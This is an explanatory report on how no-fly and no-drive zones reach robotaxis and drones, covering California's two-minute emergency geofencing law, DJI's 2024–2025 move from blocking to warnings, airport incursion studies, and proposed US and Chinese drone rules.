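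### A closure within two minutes

Emergency closures have to be sent over the same link. AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. The California State Assembly (2024) described the law as a response to events in San Francisco, where robotaxis had hindered firefighters and driven into crime scenes. It took effect on 1 July 2026, a date chosen to give companies time to comply.

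Under *California § 38751*, as published by Counsel Stack, a police officer, dispatcher or other first responder may send the company an "emergency geofencing message". Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The message must state how long the closure will last, and an official can extend it. The company must also answer its emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, less than a hundredth of the time the dispatcher waited during the power cut.

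The two-minute limit applies only to the company's order to its cars, and the law sets no deadline for emptying the area. A car at 25 mph travels 1.3 km in two minutes. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier for drones, braking at 3 m/s² adds only 21 metres. So a car 1 km from a fire could arrive before the company had to send the order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the requirements more strictly. Cars inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule.

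A stored file cannot meet this duty by itself, because the company signs it before the closure exists. The company could make the files expire quickly, but then even a short outage would stop the fleet. The table compares four designs, and its last column shows what would happen in a 20-minute outage like Cruise's in May 2022.

| Design | Longest wait for a closure while the link works | What the car does in a 20-minute outage |
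|---|---|---|
| File valid for 1 hour, replaced every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Keeps driving and may miss a closure |
| File valid for 2 minutes, replaced every minute | 1 minute | Stops for 18 to 19 minutes |
| Stored map, with closures sent as they happen | Seconds | Keeps driving and may miss a closure |
| As above, with a signed "no change" notice every 30 seconds, and the car parks after 5 minutes without one | Seconds | Drives for 5 minutes, then parks for about 15 |

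The last design seems the best fit. Its messages can add restrictions to the stored map but never remove them, as suggested earlier for aviation authorities. Its notices serve the same purpose as the timestamp files. Five minutes is arbitrary, and a company might choose a shorter period near a hospital or a longer one on a road with nowhere to stop.

The law does not require a signature on the official's message. It allows any "commonly available" method of communication and lets the official name a street address, a junction or coordinates. An address marks only a point, so the company or its software has to decide which streets around it to close. The company also has to check that the sender is a real official. When an agency wants to use the system, the company has 30 business days to give it the necessary information, and the two could agree on passwords or keys then. The cars never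 check any of this, because they accept instructions from the company's server. A false message, though it could not send a car into a fire, could empty a district of taxis or push dozens of cars onto one detour.

The draft rules instead kept an area closed until the agency that had asked for the closure cleared it. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected that dispatchers and first responders would have to spend time clearing old messages. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the DMV agreed and restored the law's version, in which a closure ends at its stated time. The quarry drone's permission also had an end time, but the drone had to stop flying when the file expired, whereas cars can return when a closure expires. An official who forgets to extend a closure could therefore let cars into a fire scene that is still active.

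SFMTA also pointed out that the draft required redundant networks for the link between the company and its cars but not for the hotline between emergency officials and the company. The adopted text keeps that difference, although the hotline was one of the things that failed in the power cut.

### Closures since July 2026

The first big test of the new arrangements came three days after the law took effect, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the San Francisco waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. The city had planned a geofence, but robotaxis still stalled in travel lanes, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them because the trucks were stuck in the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, according to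 ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power.

Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that Waymo said unplanned road closures had contributed to the jam. If so, the cars had the planned boundary but lacked the changes made that night. The jam also shows that a car can follow an order to leave an area only if the road out is clear. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies adapt their routes in real time during emergencies, share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars can cope with large events.

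For Fleet Week in October, the city drew a wider boundary, which CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* lists street by street. Robotaxis could not serve the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and the whole of the Presidio was off limits. Ordinary taxis and ride-hailing cars had no such restriction. Because the city announced the hours beforehand, a company could have stored this closure in a file with start and end times, and its cars could have obeyed it without a connection.

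Planned closures like these provide little evidence of how the two-minute duty works in practice. In its new reporting rules, the DMV highlights system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, but not response times to geofencing messages. SFMTA had suggested in 2025 that the state and its cities review those responses regularly. Without a record of response times, outsiders can't tell whether a company that sends its order in two minutes also gets its cars out in five minutes or in an hour.

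The regulator can also shrink a service area at short notice. In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Such an order is simple to apply in a stored road map, because the company can mark every freeway as forbidden and the planner will avoid them. Under the DMV's rules, a company can ask for a hearing within five days of such an order, which stays in force in the meantime.

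Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a new rule will penalise companies when one of their cars blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

### Trucks on fixed routes

The same rules opened California's roads to driverless trucks, with tighter limits on where they may drive. A truck of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more may drive itself only on specified routes that are legal for its size and weight. It may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between places such as depots, fuel stations and customers' sites. The DMV first wanted each manufacturer to list every such road, but dropped this after companies said the list would be a burden to maintain.

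Emergency closures are harder for trucks than for taxis because the obvious detour may have a low or weak bridge. The rules therefore forbid staff from choosing a detour using only an ordinary commercial mapping program that does not show which roads the truck may legally use. If a detour conflicts with the truck's height, length or weight limits, the company must ensure the truck can park legally while somebody checks the road. AB 1777 exempts heavy trucks from some of its requirements, including the two-way voice device for first responders, but not from the two-minute duty.

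### Pulling over and landing

Unlike a drone, a car without a valid answer can park and wait. Parking uses little energy, although the cars that ran flat on 4 July show that a car cannot wait indefinitely. A drone with a 25-minute battery would use most of it hovering through a 20-minute outage. A car company can therefore set a strict limit on how long its cars may drive without an update, while the two end times described earlier suit a drone better.

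A stopped car causes more trouble than a grounded drone. A small drone that lands in a field is in nobody's way, and its owner can walk over and pick it up. Sixty cars stopped in travel lanes block buses and ambulances, and in July they also blocked the tow trucks that came to remove them. A fail-closed rule is safe for a car only if the car can still drive itself to the kerb, so it needs an onboard map of stopping places that remains usable after everything else has expired.

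## From 2024: DJI's move from blocking to warning

DJI had blocked flights in restricted zones since 2013, though no law required it to. From 2024, while California was tightening its rules on where robotaxis could go, DJI replaced those zones with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

DJI made the change in stages. In January 2024 it updated drones in the UK and several EU countries, starting with those whose official maps met the technical standards, such as Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. The rest of the EU was added in January 2025, as was the United States, starting on 13 January.

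In the United States, DJI's flight apps replaced the company's own map with official FAA data, and former restricted zones became enhanced warning zones. Previously, a pilot at the centre of a busy airport needed a custom licence approved by a DJI employee to take off. Now the pilot can take off after responding to an alert in the app.

The change makes some map errors much less disruptive. If a drone blocks flights, a zone drawn too large can ground a legal flight until someone at DJI reviews the case, whereas a drone that only warns lets the pilot continue after a tap on the screen. A zone missing from the map does the same harm under either system, because the drone neither blocks nor warns.

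Owners received the new map only if they connected the app to the internet and pressed "Update". A drone that was never updated presumably kept blocking flights in the old zones. The usual danger of an outdated zone file is that the vehicle will enter a newly closed area, but here the old file was stricter than the new one.

### DJI's reasons

DJI argued that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight and that the new arrangement returns control to the operator. By 2025, unlike in 2013, authorities in the United States, the UK and the EU had defined their own zones and were enforcing them.

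DJI also said that detection and enforcement are much easier with Remote ID, the US requirement that drones broadcast their registration and location by radio while they fly. But Remote ID helps the police find the pilot once the drone is in the air, whereas a geofence can stop the drone from taking off. At 15 m/s, a drone covers 900 metres in a minute, so it could reach an airport's approach path long before an officer reached the pilot.

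DJI used to draw its own zones around airports, and they did not always match the FAA's. A pilot with FAA permission could find the drone blocked, and a pilot outside every DJI zone could still be breaking the law. Pilots now see the FAA's boundaries instead.

A drone that uses official zone data can still allow an illegal take-off. In Europe, where DJI switched its class-marked drones to national zone files in January 2026, Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let* warns Czech pilots that a clear DJI map is not permission to fly. They also have to check DroneMap, the official Czech map since September 2025, for restrictions at the planned height and time and for conditions such as the zone manager's consent.

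### The critics and the Los Angeles collision

A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that the team had detected a DJI drone or its controller being switched off and on inside restricted airspace "dozens and dozens" of times, evidently because the pilot could not work out why the motors would not start. The block gave the team time to send police officers to find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone took off. The writer expected more flights in restricted airspace without the block, and doubted that Remote ID could make up for its loss, because some versions have technical limits and many owners of older drones probably don't comply.

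The same writer conceded that the zones had never fully closed any airspace, since a pilot could unlock them or use a hack, and agreed with DJI that the pilot is responsible for checking. This leaves a fairly modest claim, that blocking delayed careless pilots. It is one person's recollection, from sites important enough to have a counter-drone team. But it is direct evidence of flights that the geofence stopped, which counts of airborne drones cannot provide.

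On 9 January 2025, four days before DJI's change took effect in the United States, a small consumer drone hit a Canadian firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing. The crew landed safely, and the drone's pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal charge.

The collision is poor evidence against the change because DJI's blocking was still in force in the United States that day. If anything, the crash shows a limit of the old system. DJI sent temporary restrictions only to pilots who were online, so a drone relying on its stored zones could have lacked that week's closure.

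### Recorded flights near airports

AeroScope is a DJI receiver that identifies and tracks the company's drones by their radio signals. According to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, a team from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University mounted one on a building near Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida. Over 13 days in May 2018, it detected 192 flights by 73 drones. About 13 of these flights (6.8%) went above 400 feet, the usual US limit. One came within a quarter of a nautical mile (about 460 metres) of the airport's approach path.

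DJI's geofence was still blocking flights in 2018, but it did not keep every drone clear of the approach. Flights above 400 feet are weak evidence of how well the geofence worked, because its zones did not enforce that limit. Even in the outer ring of DJI's altitude zones, the ceiling was 150 metres (492 feet).

The team also collected data around Lakeland and Tampa. Ryan Wallace, who led the work, said in AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* that he would not call the results representative of the whole country.

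Robbins and Wallace write in *Assessing sUAS Operator Flight Behavior & Potential Interference with Aviation Operations* that their AeroScope work was meant to determine, among other things, how effective geofencing is. Flight tracks can provide only half of the answer, because flights that the geofence stopped leave no track. A researcher can lay DJI's zones over the tracks and count the flights inside them, which got through because the pilot had an unlock, had altered the drone or had taken off without a satellite fix.

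If ten flights got through the geofence, their tracks would look the same whether it had stopped another ten (50% of attempts) or another 190 (95%). To tell these cases apart, a receiver would also have to log drones that somebody switched on inside a zone but never flew, as the counter-drone team did informally.

The Embry-Riddle team wanted manufacturers to keep their geofences but connect them to the FAA's systems for authorising flights near airports, so that FAA approval could also lift the manufacturer's block. That would have spared pilots from having to get permission twice, which Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, later complained about. DJI instead adopted the FAA's map and dropped the block.

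The zones may have been the wrong shape. General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) reports that Embry-Riddle and the company Unmanned Robotic Systems Analysis identified 24 cases around Dallas-Fort Worth airport, between August 2018 and July 2021, in which a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft. Most happened within 1.5 miles of a runway's approach or departure zone. The researchers proposed extending the drone exclusion zone at the ends of high-risk runways from about 1 mile to 3.5 miles.

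The geometry of a landing supports them. An airliner on the usual 3-degree descent crosses the end of the runway at about 50 feet, so one mile out it is at roughly 330 feet, below the 400 feet to which drones may generally fly. At 3.5 miles it is above 1,000 feet. Even a geofence that matched the one-mile zone exactly would let a drone climb into the path of a landing aircraft just outside it.

### Why sighting reports cannot settle it

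The FAA collects reports from pilots of crewed aircraft who see drones. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) gives an average of 147 reports a month in 2016 and 188 a month in the first three quarters of 2017. Reports rose 28% while DJI's blocking was in force, but the number of drones was also growing, so the rise doesn't show that blocking failed.

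Comparing sighting reports from before and after January 2025 has the same weakness and several more. The reports are unverified, and a pilot who passes a small object at 150 knots has only a second or two to tell a drone from a bird or a balloon. The reports also don't show the drone operator's intent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that unauthorised flights near airports may be errant or malicious, and blocking would probably reduce mainly the errant ones.

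Monthly report counts are also noisy. If an average month brings 188 reports, chance alone will typically move the count by about 14 in either direction. A real 10% increase would add 19, which is hard to distinguish from chance in any single month, and the amount of flying also varies with the season. Most incursions probably go unseen. To use invented figures, if blocking had stopped 100 flights a month and pilots would have reported one in twenty of them, ending it would add five reports a month, too few to detect.

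The starting date is also imprecise, because each drone changed only when its owner installed the update. The mix of drones in use has been changing for other reasons too. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) describes rules that took effect on 13 October 2026, under which the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, will not authorise devices containing electronic components from companies on its list of security risks. The first tariffs on drones began the previous month. If Americans buy fewer DJI drones as a result, sightings after 2025 will increasingly involve aircraft that never had DJI's geofence.

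Europe offers a better comparison because DJI removed the blocks there in stages. Researchers could compare the change in incursions during 2024 in Belgium, Germany and France with the change in countries where the blocks stayed until January 2025. This would largely cancel out trends common to the whole continent, such as growing drone sales. The comparison would still be imperfect, because DJI began with the countries that had the best maps, and pilots there may have been better informed.

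### American and Chinese rules in late 2026

Now that DJI has removed its block, any duty to stay out of a zone comes from the law. The table shows how zone data reach the drone under DJI's current system and under three sets of rules, two of which are still proposals.

| System | Status | Who has to act on the boundary | Signature on the data | Stored or fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's zones in the US | In use since January 2025 | The pilot, after a warning | None mentioned in DJI's announcement | Fetched as an app update, then stored |
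| Part 108 approved areas | Proposed, final rule due 7 December 2026 | The operator | FAA's fact sheet requires protection of data but names no method | Not specified in the fact sheet |
| Restrictions over fixed sites | Proposed in May 2026 | The operator | None mentioned in the proposal's summary | Published on the FAA's website |
| China's electronic fence | In force since June 2024 | The drone system | No separate heading for it in the standard | Probably stored, since the duty falls on the drone system |

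#### Part 108

Part 108 is the FAA's planned rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The FAA (2025) published the proposal in August 2025, and by January 2026 the docket listed more than a million comments. On 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the rule (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

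Under the proposal, the FAA would approve the area of each operation. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the operator would submit the area's boundaries, the approximate number of flights a day, and the sites for take-off, landing and loading. The company would be responsible for keeping its drones inside this area, whereas India's permission artefact restricted the aircraft itself. An American operator would have to report any malfunction that led to a flight into an unauthorised area, so the FAA would learn of such a breach afterwards.

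Each flight would have a second boundary. According to Pilot Institute, the operator would share an "operational intent", one or more blocks of airspace with start and end times, much like the quarry permission from the first section. Companies called automated data service providers could then check different operators' plans for overlaps and monitor whether each drone follows its own plan. In places within a mile of a group of 25 or more people, operators would have to resolve such overlaps by an approved method before flying.

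Comparing plans requires a connection, because no drone can know in advance what other operators will file, but staying inside the approved area does not. The proposal requires procedures for lost communications, and a drone that has lost its link must get home or land using only what it carries. A sensible operator would therefore store the boundary on board whatever the final rule says, and the duty to protect data from unauthorised access would be a good reason to sign the boundary.

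Operators object to the area approvals. DLA Piper (2025) quotes a coalition that includes the Drone Service Providers Alliance, which said the step "effectively becomes another waiver system" and asked for objective criteria so that companies could judge an area themselves. India's operators made the same complaint about approvals that the signed file did not replace, and it is partly justified. But each company would have to turn a published criterion such as population density into a boundary, and the FAA would not see mistakes made in that step.

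Part 108 would not replace the blocking that DJI dropped. It covers flights beyond the pilot's sight, while most consumer pilots have to keep their drones in view. It also accepts only aircraft made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement, which excludes DJI's drones.

#### Restrictions over fixed sites

In 2016 Congress told the FAA to let operators of sites such as refineries and amusement parks request restrictions on drone flights overhead. The FAA (2026) proposed a procedure for these requests in May 2026. In July DroneXL stressed that no such restriction yet existed and that each operator would have to apply and justify the request.

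The restriction would be a legal designation that lets pilots know where not to fly and lets the police act against those who fly there anyway. It would not authorise the site to set up its own geofence. After approval, the FAA would publish the restriction in the Federal Register and on its website. The proposal's summary does not specify a file format that a drone could load, although the FAA already publishes other drone data online.

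The data would suit an offline check. The restrictions would cover only fixed sites, not temporary events (DroneLife, 2026). Each would last five years, and a part-time one would apply for no more than 290 consecutive days a year (FAA, 2026), so a file could hold the dates long in advance. The FAA's cost estimate assumes just over 9,000 sites, which would take up about 9 megabytes at an assumed one kilobyte each.

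The exceptions are harder to put in a file. Certificated operators could cross a standard restriction if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time, so the same position could be legal for one drone and illegal for another. A drone that blocked every flight in the zone would stop the legal ones, as DJI's did. To tell them apart offline, it would also need a signed credential showing who is flying it, and even that could not prove the operator had notified the site.

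#### China's electronic fence

China's national standard GB 42590-2023, mandatory since 1 June 2024, requires civil drones to have onboard electronic fences. It sets safety requirements under 17 headings, which also include Remote ID and protection of the data link, meaning the radio connection. No heading covers where the zone data comes from, so, judging by its outline, the standard treats the fence as a safety function rather than an instruction signed by an authority.

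The authorities rely on the law as well as the fence. Since 1 January 2026, a revised law has counted unauthorised drone flights among "acts endangering public safety", according to Global Times' *Individual penalized for illegally flying drone into military aircraft flight path* (2026). The article describes an internet company employee who knowingly flew near a military airfield, filmed there and shared the clips with friends. It does not identify his drone or say whether it had a fence, so the case shows only that a no-fly zone did not stop him.

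Beijing has gone furthest in restricting drones. RMF24's *Pekin zakazuje używania dronów. Wielka strefa ograniczeń niemal równa Polsce* reports that since 15 November 2026 nobody may own, store or bring a drone or its main components into the city, even in transit. In May the city had ordered owners to register their drones. Owners who registered by the end of July could claim up to 3,000 yuan per drone, and others could send theirs out of the city. Police now enforce the ban by confiscating drones and fining their owners, regardless of the zones stored on the aircraft.
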